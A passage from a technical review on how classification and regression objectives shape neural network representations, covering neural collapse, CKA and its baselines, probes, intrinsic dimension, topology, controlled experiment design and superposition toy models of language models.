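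A simpler set of tasks suggests why models with no task in common converge. Suppose each task is to say which side of a given line a city lies on. One such task only divides the cities into two groups, but with many randomly placed lines, the number that pass between two cities is, on average, proportional to the distance between them. Cities 1,000 kilometres apart therefore differ on twice as many answers, on average, as cities 500 kilometres apart. If each answer is a 0 or a 1, the number of differing answers is also the squared distance between the two cities' lists of answers.

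The combined labels therefore contain a continuous map, although each label is categorical. Another large set of random lines would give almost the same distances, so two networks trained on entirely different lines could learn similar geometry. The lines need to run in different directions, because labels from parallel lines would give only one coordinate.

In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), recurrent networks learned many classification tasks that depended on the same two hidden variables. When the tasks covered the space of those variables, the networks developed a continuous two-dimensional map of it. Classification can therefore produce continuous geometry if the network learns enough different classifications of the same inputs. Park's tasks involve several cities at a time, so the argument about lines applies to them only by analogy.

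Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with permutations (reorderings of a list of numbers) in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* and found much weaker convergence. They trained small transformers to count properties such as descents, the places where a number is followed by a smaller one. Each count is a single token, so these models also treat numbers as categories.

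Pairs of models trained on one property each had an average CKA of 0.14 when the two properties were mathematically related and 0.09 when they were not. When each model was trained on four properties, with none shared between the two models, the averages were between 0.27 and 0.36. Similarity again rose with the number of tasks, but the values are far below Park's 0.85. One likely reason is that all of Park's tasks depend on the same two coordinates per city, while the properties of a permutation share no such simple basis. Meng and colleagues also trained for much less time, on about 1.3 million examples per model.

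Their probe results pose a problem for Xie and colleagues' explanation. Permutations differ in many properties, whichever property the model learns to count. Yet in models trained on one property, probes for properties outside the training task explained only 21% of the variance, about the same as in untrained models (22%). In models trained on eight properties, they explained 31%. So variation in other properties is not always enough for a network to represent them in a form that probes can read. It may matter whether those properties help with the task, as an object's identity helps in estimating its distance.

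Meng and colleagues also compared models trained on related properties of permutations. For example, the number of descents in a permutation equals the number of recoils in its inverse. The CKA between the descents model and the recoils model rose when one received a permutation and the other its inverse. For all eight pairs of related properties, the correct transformation gave a higher CKA than either no transformation or the wrong one. Models that seem to have little in common on identical inputs can therefore be doing partly equivalent computations.

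### New cities after training

Two tasks with similar features may still change a network in different ways. Park added Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, and trained the seven-task model further on questions about these cities. If the tasks shared one map, learning the new cities through one task should have made them usable in all the others.

After further training on angles, the model could use the new cities to a significant degree in every task, but after further training on distances, it could use them only for distances. When it trained on distance together with another task, it did less well than when it trained on the better of the two alone.

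Probes fitted to the original cities also misplaced the new ones. Their errors were nearly ten times as large when the further training included distances. When Park included Atlantis from the start, the probes located its cities as accurately as any others, so its location in the ocean did not cause the errors. A model twice as wide had the same difficulty with distance.

The tasks that generalised poorly tended to be those whose single-task models had low CKA with the others. This is puzzling because the seven-task model had learned all the tasks together. It suggests that the objective still affects how training changes the weights after the features have formed a common map. But the evidence comes mostly from one unusual task, and Park presents the link as correlational.

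### How the two results fit together

Park's models show that geometry can differ even when the loss is the same. The models shared a loss, output layer and answer format, so the threads and sheets must come from the tasks, apart from random variation between runs. The models cannot show how much the loss matters, because none was trained with squared error. A model that predicted distances as a single number might or might not have formed threads too.

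In the image networks of Xie and colleagues, changing the loss, the target and the number of outputs together had little effect on the early and middle layers. This is fairly strong evidence against a large difference between regression and classification in those layers, at least for varied images and as far as CKA can detect. It is much weaker evidence about the last layers, which diverged for reasons that are still unknown. Kornblith and colleagues compared nine losses on the same labels and found that the loss alone can change the late layers. But all of their networks were classifiers, so the experiment does not settle how much of the difference between a distance network and a category network comes from the loss.

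Differences in the inputs probably explain much of the apparent disagreement. Photographs of similar objects already have similar pixels, and a convolutional network starts from that similarity whatever its task. Park's city numbers don't indicate which cities are near each other. City 1234 may be on the other side of the world from city 1235, so the model has to build any geometry from the answers it learns to predict.

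The pattern across layers fits this explanation. In the image networks, features were most alike near the input and diverged towards the output. In Park's single-task models, CKA was lower in the third layer than in the later ones, as we would expect if the models had to compute the cities' positions before they could share a map. The studies also differ in architecture and in where the features were measured, so the inputs may not be the only reason.

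Both studies lack the training run that would isolate the effect of the objective. The image study would need a network that classifies binned distances with cross-entropy, to compare with the one that estimates distance with squared error. The city study would need a transformer with a single numerical output instead of digits.

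## How to design and measure a controlled comparison

When the target is continuous, it is fairly easy to add training runs that separate the loss from the rest of the task, because an experimenter can relabel the same inputs in several ways. Measuring the outcome is harder, since two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of networks. Many of the controls below appear in the experiments described so far, but none of those experiments combines them all.

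### Five sets of labels

Suppose the inputs are photographs of faces aged 1 to 100, with the same number in each ten-year bin, because unequal bins would distort a classifier's geometry for reasons unrelated to the loss. Five conditions combine different label codes with different losses.

| Labels | Target for a face aged 56 | Loss | Outputs | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number | 56 | squared error | 1 | – |
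| bin centre | 55.5 | squared error | 1 | rounding |
| one-hot | 1 in the sixth place | squared error | 10 | label code and outputs |
| hard bins | 1 in the sixth place | cross-entropy | 10 | loss |
| soft bins | most weight on the sixth place, some on its neighbours | cross-entropy | 10 | distances between labels |

The feature extractor, its starting weights and the order of the training examples should be the same in all five conditions. Only the output layer has to differ. Drawing the starting weights and the data order from one stream of random numbers can easily break this match by accident, because a ten-row output layer uses more numbers than a single row, which changes everything drawn afterwards. Using separate streams avoids the problem.

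Training a network on ages rounded to bin centres shows whether discrete targets alone produce clusters. Yi and colleagues trained such a network but measured only its outputs. Switching from one-hot labels to hard bins changes only the loss.

The soft bins allow an unusually sharp test. With the bell-shaped weights of Stewart and colleagues, of width $\sigma$ around each bin centre $c_i$, the scores that reproduce the label for age $y$ are

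$$s_i=-\frac{(y-c_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}=-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{y\,c_i}{\sigma^2}-\frac{c_i^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The $y^2$ term is the same for every bin, so it cancels in the softmax. The offsets can supply the $c_i^2$ term because it doesn't vary between faces. The remaining term is $y$ multiplied by a fixed number for each bin, which features on a line can provide. In the unconstrained feature model with very weak penalties, the line is also the solution with the smallest penalty. The model therefore predicts a simplex for hard bins and a line for soft bins, although both conditions use cross-entropy and ten outputs.

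### Shuffled bins

Shuffling the bins tests whether their order matters, but the effect depends on how the labels are encoded. With one-hot labels, shuffling only reorders the rows of the output weights, so a difference between shuffled and unshuffled runs that is larger than the variation between seeds would point to a bug.

The shuffle changes the task when the targets are bin centres or soft bins. For example, the 51–60 bin might receive the centre 15.5, which puts its label next to those of small children. The labels determine the order of the last layer's features if the features follow the shuffled order, whereas the order comes from the faces if the features stay in order of age. The shuffled target jumps up and down with age and is harder to learn, so this comparison is fair only between networks with similar training errors.

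For networks trained on one-hot labels, an experimenter can use a different shuffle, dividing the ages into 20 five-year groups and pairing the groups at random, so that one class might contain ages 6–10 and 71–75. The two groups should remain far apart in layers that mostly reflect how similar the faces are. The layer where they merge shows how far back in the network the labels have an effect.

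A control that takes less compute is to shuffle the groups only when computing the measure. *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, 2023) compared ResNet-50 networks trained with and without labels. The point clouds for different object categories had more similar orientations in the networks trained without labels. This difference disappeared when the researchers assigned images to groups at random, which shows that it depended on the categories and was not a general property of the features.

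### Outputs, weight decay and training time

One confound remains in the table: the step from bin centres to one-hot labels also raises the number of outputs from one to ten. Giving the single-number network ten copies of its target separates the two changes. Dividing each copy by $\sqrt{10}$ keeps the total variance of the target the same, so the balance between error and weight decay does not change in the unconstrained feature model. Varying the number of bins is a useful second check, although it also changes how detailed the labels are.

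The same weight decay has different effects in different conditions. Under squared error, ages scaled to variance 1 disappear from the model's features when $c$, the product of the two penalties, passes 1, but one-hot labels for ten equal bins disappear at 0.1. Multiplying the one-hot labels by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the thresholds equal. Cross-entropy has no such exact correction, so each condition needs runs at several values of weight decay, including zero. A difference that appears at only one value may be due to the strength of the regularisation.

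The result can also depend on when in training the features are measured. In the angle task Park examined in detail, the features of the cities settled in about the first 15% of training, while the loss kept falling. Collapse, by contrast, usually develops after the training error has levelled off. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) compared mislabelled training examples with the rest and found no difference at epoch 10 in the loops formed by their features. By epoch 50, a difference had appeared across eight seeds at each of two noise settings.

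An experiment covers these cases if it saves each network at the start of training, when its training error levels off, and several times after that. Networks learn at different speeds under different losses, so it makes sense to compare the conditions both after the same number of steps and at the same training error.

### The spread between seeds

Two networks trained with the same labels and loss but different random seeds learn somewhat different features. A difference between objectives matters only if it is larger than the difference between seeds. Xie and colleagues included this comparison in their design, using 2,000 held-out images and four layers.

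Two networks that start from the same weights may stay more alike than two that do not, which could hide an effect of the objective. Pairs that cross two conditions should therefore come from different seeds, as pairs within a condition do. Five seeds per condition give ten pairs within each condition and twenty between two conditions. These pairs are not independent because they share networks, so error bars should come from resampling whole seeds.

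It also helps to check that every network learned its task. Park's line-crossing model had a CKA near zero with the others because its training had failed, so the low score is little evidence of the geometry the task would produce if a network learned it.

### What each measure takes in and leaves out

| Measure | Input | Result | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| collapse scores | one layer's features and the labels, sometimes the weights | distance from an expected shape | shapes other than the expected one |
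| CKA | two networks' features for the same inputs | similarity from 0 to 1 | which directions differ, and how single units behave |
| linear probe | features and one known quantity | error on new examples | every quantity not tested |
| intrinsic dimension | distances between neighbouring points | a number of dimensions | order and overall shape |
| persistent homology | all pairwise distances | a list of separate pieces, loops and cavities | order, straightness and angles |
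| manifold capacity | features grouped by class or target value | groups per dimension that a linear readout can handle | nonlinear readouts |

Collapse scores can mislead when the features have a shape that the score was not designed for. If features are spread evenly along a line, with no clusters, and the line is cut into $K$ equal bins, the variance within bins is $1/K^2$ of the total. With ten bins, the within-class share is therefore 0.01, which looks like nearly complete collapse. The noise share that Rangamani and Unal use for regression can err in the opposite direction. With one target, it counts everything outside the top principal component as noise, so a perfect simplex of ten classes has a noise share of 8/9. Reporting both scores for every network, along with the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, makes these cases easy to recognise.

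As Park notes, a linear probe finds only what the experimenter looks for. In the face experiment, probing for age, position within a bin and a property outside the task, such as identity, would be more informative than probing for age alone. The probes need to be tested on new examples, because a probe with more features than training examples can usually fit random labels perfectly.

### The trouble with similarity scores

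CKA is above zero even for unrelated features. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this above-zero baseline grows with the number of features relative to the number of inputs. If both networks have $d$ independent features of equal variance, the baseline on $n$ inputs is roughly $d/(n+d)$, or about 0.20 for 512 features and 2,000 images. Trained features vary mostly in a few directions, so their baseline is usually lower.

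This happens because each input is also compared with itself. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that a debiased CKA, which corrects for these self-comparisons, solves the problem in practice. But Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased.

Gröger and colleagues use permutation instead. They repeatedly shuffle which input in one network goes with which input in the other, and recompute the score each time. They then set a high percentile of the shuffled scores, $\tau$, as the new zero and rescale any score $s$ above it to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$. Researchers often search all pairs of layers and report the best match, which favours deeper networks, and the same shuffling can correct for this. After these corrections, most of the apparent convergence between large vision and language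 models disappeared from global measures such as CKA, but the nearest neighbours of inputs still overlapped between models.

A comparison of objectives needs two baselines. Permuted scores show how similar unrelated features would be, and the spread between seeds shows how similar two networks with the same objective are. The permuted baseline is not enough alone because two networks trained on the same faces will almost always be more similar than shuffled ones, whatever their losses.

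Xiong and colleagues study the distance between the two centred similarity matrices before CKA's normalisation. This distance has an unbiased estimator, and the bound on its sampling error depends on the number of inputs and units but does not worsen as the inputs become more complex. For error bars, they recommend resampling inputs and units together, except when the distance is close to zero, where a permutation test is more reliable. Without normalisation, however, the distance is large whenever one network's feature vectors are longer. Cross-entropy with little weight decay produces longer feature vectors, so they need rescaling first.

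CKA can be low even when two networks compute the same function, and more data does not fix this. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA between such networks can tend to zero, because duplicated units add weight to a direction. For example, suppose two networks contain the same two independent features, but one has ten copies of the first and one of the second, while the other has one copy of the first and ten of the second. Their CKA is $20/101\approx0.20$, although the same information is available in both.

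A similarity measure can also miss a real difference. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks on MNIST with and without an extra loss that made hidden units specialise in particular digits. Over 20 seeds, the average CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 with or without the extra loss. But with the extra loss, a score for how the units are organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502, and accuracy on heavily blurred digits fell from 31.8% to 28.2%. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that none of the common similarity measures suits features on highly curved surfaces.

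### Dimension, topology and capacity

TwoNN, which estimates intrinsic dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours, can overestimate or underestimate it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested it on 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of known dimension and found that the estimates were too low, with a gap that grew with the true dimension. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes this underestimation to the edges of finite datasets and treats the estimates as lower bounds.

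That reading is unsafe when the features are noisy. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), TwoNN estimated a dimension of 18.7 for data whose true dimension was 1. The data were 500 points with noise of 0.05 added in 32 dimensions. On a circle of radius 1, neighbours among 500 points are about 0.013 apart on average, much less than the noise, so the nearest neighbours reflect the noise rather than the circle.

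A similar problem can arise in a nearly collapsed regression network. Its features form a thin band, and if the spacing between points along the band is smaller than the band's thickness, the estimate reflects the dimension of the leftover scatter. Running the estimator on artificial features of known dimension, with the same number of points and similar noise, shows whether it can be trusted for a given network.

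Evenly spaced targets also make TwoNN overestimate dimension. *IdEst* (2026) placed points at regular intervals along a helix, which has dimension 1, and the TwoNN estimate grew without limit as the number of points increased. TwoNN assumes that points are randomly placed. When they are evenly spaced, each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, which produces a very high estimate. An estimator based on the shortest network of links joining all the points converged to 1.

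Persistent homology links all points closer than some distance and gradually increases that distance. As *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024) explains, the resulting diagram records the distances at which each separate piece or loop appears and disappears, and short-lived ones are often noise. The bottleneck distance compares two diagrams by matching their entries as closely as possible. A simpler summary, the Betti curve, only counts the pieces or loops present at each distance. *Topological Data Analysis and Topological Deep Learning Beyond Persistent Homology* (2025) points out that different diagrams can give the same curve.

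This method is well suited to testing whether ten age bins form separate clusters or one band, but it requires dense sampling. With few faces near a bin boundary, a continuous band may appear broken. *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) also warns that topology adds little when the important difference is not topological, and a plain statistic may then do better. In the noisy-label study, the average length of the feature vectors tracked the amount of label noise more closely than the topological measure did.

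Manifold capacity measures how efficiently a layer separates groups of inputs. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) treats each class as a cloud of points and randomly labels each one plus or minus. It then projects the clouds onto fewer and fewer random dimensions to find the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can still separate plus from minus. Capacity is the number of classes divided by that number of dimensions. If the classes are age groups, the random labels are as likely to group children with pensioners as with teenagers, so the measure does not take the order of the ages into account.

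Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, extended capacity to regression. Their version keeps the true target values and counts the dimensions that a linear readout needs to predict all of them within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They divided object size and position into five bins each, and found that capacity was higher in recordings from macaque area V4 than in the image pixels, and higher still in the inferior temporal cortex. The result depends on the choice of tolerance and bins. In their theory for idealised features, the tolerance matters only relative to the spread of the targets, so comparing age in years with another quantity requires a tolerance expressed in standard deviations.

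### A line and a simplex with the same information

An idealised calculation shows how badly the measures can disagree. Take $C$ equally frequent target values, and let $t$ be the vector of these values with their average subtracted. In a fully collapsed regression network with one output, the features lie on a line at positions proportional to $t$. In a fully collapsed classifier, they form a simplex. Up to scale, the matrices of pairwise similarities are

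$$K=t\,t^{\top},\qquad L=I-\frac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$$

Having several examples of each value repeats the entries of both matrices equally and does not affect the result. CKA needs the inner product of the matrices and their sizes. Since the entries of $t$ sum to zero,

$$\langle K,L\rangle=t^{\top}L\,t=\lVert t\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert K\rVert=\lVert t\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert L\rVert=\sqrt{C-1}$$

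The size of $L$ follows from its eigenvalues, which are 1 in $C-1$ directions and 0 in the remaining one. Therefore

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert t\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2\sqrt{C-1}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{C-1}}$$

This is 0.71 for three target values and 0.10 for 100, however the values are spaced. Yet a linear probe recovers the target perfectly from both networks. The position on the line is the target itself. For the simplex, if the centred class means $m_c$ are scaled so that their inner products are the entries of $L$, the probe $w=\sum_c t_c\,m_c$ gives $w\cdot m_k=t_k$ for every value $k$.

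Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain why the two measures differ. They prove that linear CKA is the normalised average agreement between the best linear readouts of two networks over all possible targets, with a penalty on the readout weights. A linear readout from a simplex can assign any numbers to the $C$ values, such as high scores for ages 3 and 80 and low scores for all other ages, while a readout from a line can produce only multiples of age. The two networks' readouts therefore agree only on age, which becomes a smaller part of the average as $C$ grows.

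The other measures disagree too. For 100 evenly spaced values, both collapsed shapes give the following results, with one point per value for TwoNN.

| Measure | Line | Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| error of a linear probe for the target | 0 | 0 |
| spread within each target value | 0 | 0 |
| CKA with the target | 1 | 0.10 |
| variance outside the top principal component | 0 | 99% |
| TwoNN dimension | 6.6 | undefined |
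| separate pieces as the linking distance grows | 100, then 1 | 100, then 1 |
| two-way groupings that a flat boundary separates | 200 | all $2^{100}$ |
| regression capacity with zero tolerance | 100 | 1.01 |

Persistent homology gives the same diagram for the simplex and the line, apart from scale, because all the points in each shape join at once when the linking distance reaches the gap between neighbours, and neither shape has loops. The networks rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of capacity. The simplex is far better for arbitrary groupings of the ages, while the line needs only one dimension to give the age itself.

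Real networks lie between these extremes. A low CKA between a regression network and a classifier therefore doesn't show that either lacks information about the target. Both may contain that information but arrange it differently, even when probes recover it equally well from each.

### Wording a result

A useful statement of the result includes the layer, the measure, the one factor that changed, and the size of the difference alongside the variation between seeds. Without these details, a claim such as "classification and regression learn different features" is too vague to test. With invented numbers, a useful statement might read: "At the last layer, replacing hard bins with soft bins lowered the variance outside the top principal component from 85% to 30%, while seeds within a condition differed by at most 4 points. Two blocks earlier, the change was no larger than the variation between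 seeds." The statement should also include the weight decay and the stage of training, since either can create or remove such a difference.

A null result needs the same detail. If the CKA between networks trained on different objectives matches the CKA between seeds of the same objective, the experiment found no difference that CKA could detect at that layer with that many inputs. A probe for position within a bin might still reveal a difference.

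## When a finding from one kind of task holds for the other

Applying a finding from classification to regression, or the reverse, assumes that the finding depends on a particular property of the training setup and that the second task has that property too. A theorem's proof shows which properties matter, but for an experimental finding the relevant property is usually a guess, and the inference is only as reliable as the controls that support that guess.

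### Collapse and test error

Andriopoulos and colleagues (2025) argue that collapse helps classifiers generalise but makes regression networks worse. They trained regression networks of different sizes, with different amounts of weight decay, to control simulated robots and to predict artificial targets computed from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They then used TwoNN to compare the intrinsic dimension of the last-layer features with that of the targets.

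| Dataset | Target components | Dimension of inputs | Dimension of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 4.35 | 2.92 |
| Halfcheetah | 6 | 6.58 | 5.27 |
| Ant | 8 | 7.83 | 7.43 |
| MNIST | 25 | 12.76 | 8.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 27.20 | 9.51 |
| Humanoid walk, from camera images | 21 | 9.41 | 14.84 |
| Relocate, a robot hand moving an object | 30 | 6.90 | 19.82 |

In strongly collapsed networks, the features usually had a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets, a state that Andriopoulos and colleagues call over-compressed. For example, each target in Hopper consists of three torques, but the features of one collapsed network lay along a curve. Test error rose as the features' dimension fell further below that of the targets.

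When the features' dimension exceeded the targets' dimension, the way test error changed depended on the data. With 20,000 Halfcheetah examples or the clean MNIST targets, test error kept falling as the features' dimension grew. With 1,000 Halfcheetah examples or the noisier CIFAR-10 targets, test error was lowest when the two dimensions were about equal. Networks that steered a running robot from camera images also performed best when the dimensions were about equal, averaged over 100 simulated episodes each. So some compression helps regression too when data are scarce or noisy.

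The harm below the threshold is harder to attribute to collapse. Training error rose with test error, so these networks underfitted, and strong weight decay causes underfitting whether or not the features collapse. Experiments with dropout gave the same pattern, but dropout is also a form of regularisation. The robot and synthetic image experiments used a single random seed. The TwoNN estimates levelled off only above about 10,000 points, so those for networks trained on 1,000 examples may be less reliable.

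Humanoid walk and Relocate may not be stronger evidence, even though their features were over-compressed without weight decay. They are the only two tasks in the study whose inputs have fewer dimensions than their targets, and a ReLU network cannot give its features more dimensions than its inputs have, so over-compression was unavoidable. The large test errors may only mean that the inputs do not determine the targets.

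Andriopoulos and colleagues also prove that a smooth map from a lower-dimensional set of features cannot reach every point of a higher-dimensional set of targets. Such a map can still come close to every target. For example, a curve that runs back and forth across a unit square in lines 0.1 apart passes within 0.05 of every point. If the targets were spread evenly over the square, the root mean square error would be about 0.029, the same as for ten equal bins on a unit line.

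Their analysis of the unconstrained feature model shows that features can collapse without being over-compressed. Unless $c$, the product of the two penalties, is large enough to remove a direction of the targets, the optimal features collapse into $n$ dimensions but are still an invertible linear image of the targets, so none of the targets' dimensions are lost.

However, the model does not explain the curved features. Hopper's torques nearly fill three dimensions, so deleting one or two directions would leave a flat sheet or a straight line. One Halfcheetah network also had curved features, which had an intrinsic dimension of 3.6 but needed about five linear directions to contain them. The model also leaves out the possibility that strong weight decay limits how the network can compute features from its inputs.

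### Targets with fewer dimensions than outputs

Rangamani and Unal view collapse more favourably, using targets with redundant components. In SGEMM, the targets are four run times, which should vary almost entirely in one direction. They also passed 10,000 generated inputs of 20 numbers each through a random network with two hidden layers of two units, whose ten outputs varied in only two directions.

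They then trained eight-layer networks on SGEMM and ten-layer networks on the synthetic data. For each layer, they measured the share of feature variance outside the top one or two directions, instead of the top four or ten. In the collapsed layers, this share was small, and the stable rank of the features matched that of the targets. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, so it is 1 for data on a line and 2 for data that varies equally in two directions. The weights of the collapsed layers were also nearly at right angles to the feature directions outside the top one or two.

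Rangamani and Unal take this as a sign that collapsed networks learn the structure of the task instead of memorising examples. The result on dimension is good evidence that collapse can adapt to redundant targets, but weaker evidence about generalisation. Their collapsed networks had similar training and test losses, but collapse began too late in training to have produced most of that performance, and some uncollapsed networks also did well.

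The two studies are consistent. When the targets vary in one direction, one-dimensional features match the targets' dimension, and Andriopoulos and colleagues would expect this to be harmless, or even best with few examples. They are concerned about features with fewer dimensions than the targets. Both studies also found that too much weight decay raises training and test error.

The measures could still hide a real disagreement, because stable rank depends mostly on the strongest directions. For CARLA 2D in its original units, the targets have a stable rank of 1.0001, so a network that had lost the steering angle completely would still match it. Rangamani and Unal also did not estimate the intrinsic dimension of curved features. Both groups used Swimmer, Reacher and Hopper, so running TwoNN on the collapsed layers from the later study would be an easy first check.

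### The claimed benefit for classifiers

Andriopoulos and colleagues did not train classifiers for comparison and rely on earlier work as evidence that collapse is beneficial. One of their main sources is *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, in which networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer had higher test accuracy. Those networks also differed in architecture, which could affect both dimension and accuracy. Andriopoulos and colleagues also cite *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* in support, although that paper reported that the features of test images did not collapse.

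Other evidence is just as indirect. Han and colleagues measured a small late rise in test accuracy while the features were collapsing, but the weights were also changing in many other ways, so collapse may not have caused the rise. Andriopoulos and colleagues cite studies that link collapse to better transfer to new tasks, but *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* reports gains from limiting collapse. The claim that collapse helps classification but harms regression therefore has weak support on the classification side.

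The two tasks also differ because the one-hot labels of $C$ classes are separate points. Their intrinsic dimension is zero, so features cannot have a lower one. A classifier can lose label information only by merging classes, as in minority collapse, which harms accuracy. The tasks may still agree in equivalent cases, where losing variation that the targets contain is harmful but losing other variation may not be.

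To test this, an experimenter would need to change the collapse without changing the weight decay. With Halfcheetah, one group of networks could have an extra penalty on feature variance outside the top six directions, a second could have only three units in the last hidden layer, and a third could have neither restriction. To run the same test for classification, the experimenter could group the torques into clusters and train classifiers on the cluster labels. If test error rose even when the features kept the full dimension of the torques, collapse itself would be harmful. If it rose only in the three-unit networks, that would suggest over-compression was the cause.

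### One solution with two scores

Classification and regression objectives can produce exactly the same model, and that model can do well on one task and badly on the other. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2021) studies this in linear models with many more inputs than training examples. For labels of $-1$ and 1, the regression solution has the smallest weights that reproduce every training label exactly. The classification solution has the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. With enough inputs, every margin is exactly 1, so the two solutions are the same. This solution can classify new examples well even when its squared error is nearly as bad as that of always predicting zero.

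A small example shows how. Suppose one input equals the label $y$, and a million others are Gaussian noise with variance 0.002 each. There are $N=100$ training examples. The noise in each example has a total squared length of about $S=2{,}000$ and is almost at right angles to the noise in every other example. The smallest weights that fit the labels then give the informative input a weight of

$$\frac{N}{N+S}=\frac{100}{2{,}100}\approx0.048$$

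On a training example, the informative input supplies 4.8% of the label and the memorised noise supplies the rest. A new example has different noise, which adds only a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.0095, so the prediction is about $0.048\,y$. Its sign is wrong less than once in a million examples, but its mean squared error is about 0.91, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

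Multiplying all predictions by 21 would reduce the squared error to about 0.04. The model has learned the right direction but the wrong scale, and accuracy does not depend on scale.

The same effect complicates the dispute over collapse. Weight decay shrinks predictions towards their mean in both tasks. For three equal classes with one-hot labels, squared error and $c=0.01$, the optimal predictions in the unconstrained feature model are only 83% as far from the mean as the labels are, yet every training example is still classified correctly. A regression network with the same shrinkage has a higher squared error, which is the measure used to judge it. Part of the apparent difference between the tasks could therefore come from scoring classification by accuracy and regression by squared error.

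The matching experiment is to train separate models with each loss on the same binary labels, vary the number of noise inputs, and report each model's accuracy, squared error, and squared error after fitting a single scale factor on held-out data. If the squared error is high before rescaling but low afterward, the learned direction carries over but the calibration does not. Researchers need to run the same experiment on deep networks before comparing the effect of collapse across tasks.

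### Squared-error toy models of language models

Interpretability researchers often study small models trained with squared error and apply the results to language models, which are trained with cross-entropy over tokens. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced a popular small model of superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) adapted that model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* to explain why wider language models have lower losses.

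Their input $x$ has $n$ entries, one per concept, most of them zero. The model compresses it to $m$ numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

$$h=W^{\top}x,\qquad \hat x=\text{ReLU}(Wh+b)$$

with squared error as the loss. Row $i$ of $W$ is the direction of concept $i$. In the largest runs there were 10,240 concepts and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay. With weak superposition, the model represented roughly the $m$ most common concepts and ignored the rest. The loss then falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$ if the frequency of the concept at rank $i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1. With strong superposition, the model represented all concepts, and the loss came from overlaps between their directions. The squared overlaps and the loss both fell as $1/m$ for a wide range of concept frequencies.

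They tested both predictions on the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, using models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a concept and its row of output weights as its direction. The average squared cosine between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. They also measured losses on four text datasets and fitted them with a power of $m$ plus a term independent of model size. The part that depended on $m$ fell as $m^{-0.91}$, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent.

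The overlap result carries over, but mainly because it hardly depends on training. The average squared cosine between random directions in $m$ dimensions is exactly $1/m$. For 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.00100, and the lowest value any arrangement can reach is 0.00098. Almost any well-spread set of output weights would therefore match the result, whatever loss produced it.

The loss exponent is more informative. Token frequencies have $\alpha$ close to 1, so weak superposition would predict an exponent near zero, far from the measured 0.91. However, these model families get deeper as they get wider, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the transformer layers' contribution to the loss depends on depth.

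They justify the change of loss by a calculation. Suppose the final features point exactly along the correct token's row and all rows have length $\rho$. A wrong token at angle $\theta$ then has a score of $\rho\cos\theta$, and the cross-entropy depends on the average of

$$e^{\rho\cos\theta}\approx1+\rho\cos\theta+\tfrac12\rho^2\cos^2\theta$$

The last term falls as $1/m$, like the squared error. The argument also assumes that the average of $\cos\theta$ and the length $\rho$ do not change with $m$. Liu and colleagues attribute the average to tokens that can follow the same words, and argue that the ambiguity of language limits $\rho$.

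When only one concept is active, the toy model's target is a one-hot vector multiplied by a strength, which resembles a classifier's label more than an age or a torque. This makes the mismatch in objectives smaller than it seems, because the label code largely determines last-layer shape in the unconstrained feature model. A more serious difference is that the toy model reconstructs its own input, while a language model has to compute the next token from its context. Liu and colleagues also do not explain why language models reach strong superposition without the special weight adjustment used in the toy model, though they suggest that softmax or cross-entropy may be responsible.

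More detailed claims about shape have less support outside toy models. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, ran the original model 3,200 times with 1,024 equally important concepts. They measured how much of a dimension each concept has to itself:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of concept $i$. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have $D_i=1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=2/3$ each, which adds up to the plane's two dimensions. In general the sum cannot exceed $m$. Ivanov and colleagues proved that if it equals $m$, the concepts split into groups in perpendicular subspaces, and the directions within each group are evenly balanced, as in a triangle or a square. The sum was close to $m$ throughout their runs.

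Ivanov and colleagues say they verified this condition only in toy models. A similar sum in a language model would not by itself establish the same geometry, because 50,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions give a sum of about 980 without forming separate groups. Researchers would need to compare the groups themselves with those found in random weights.

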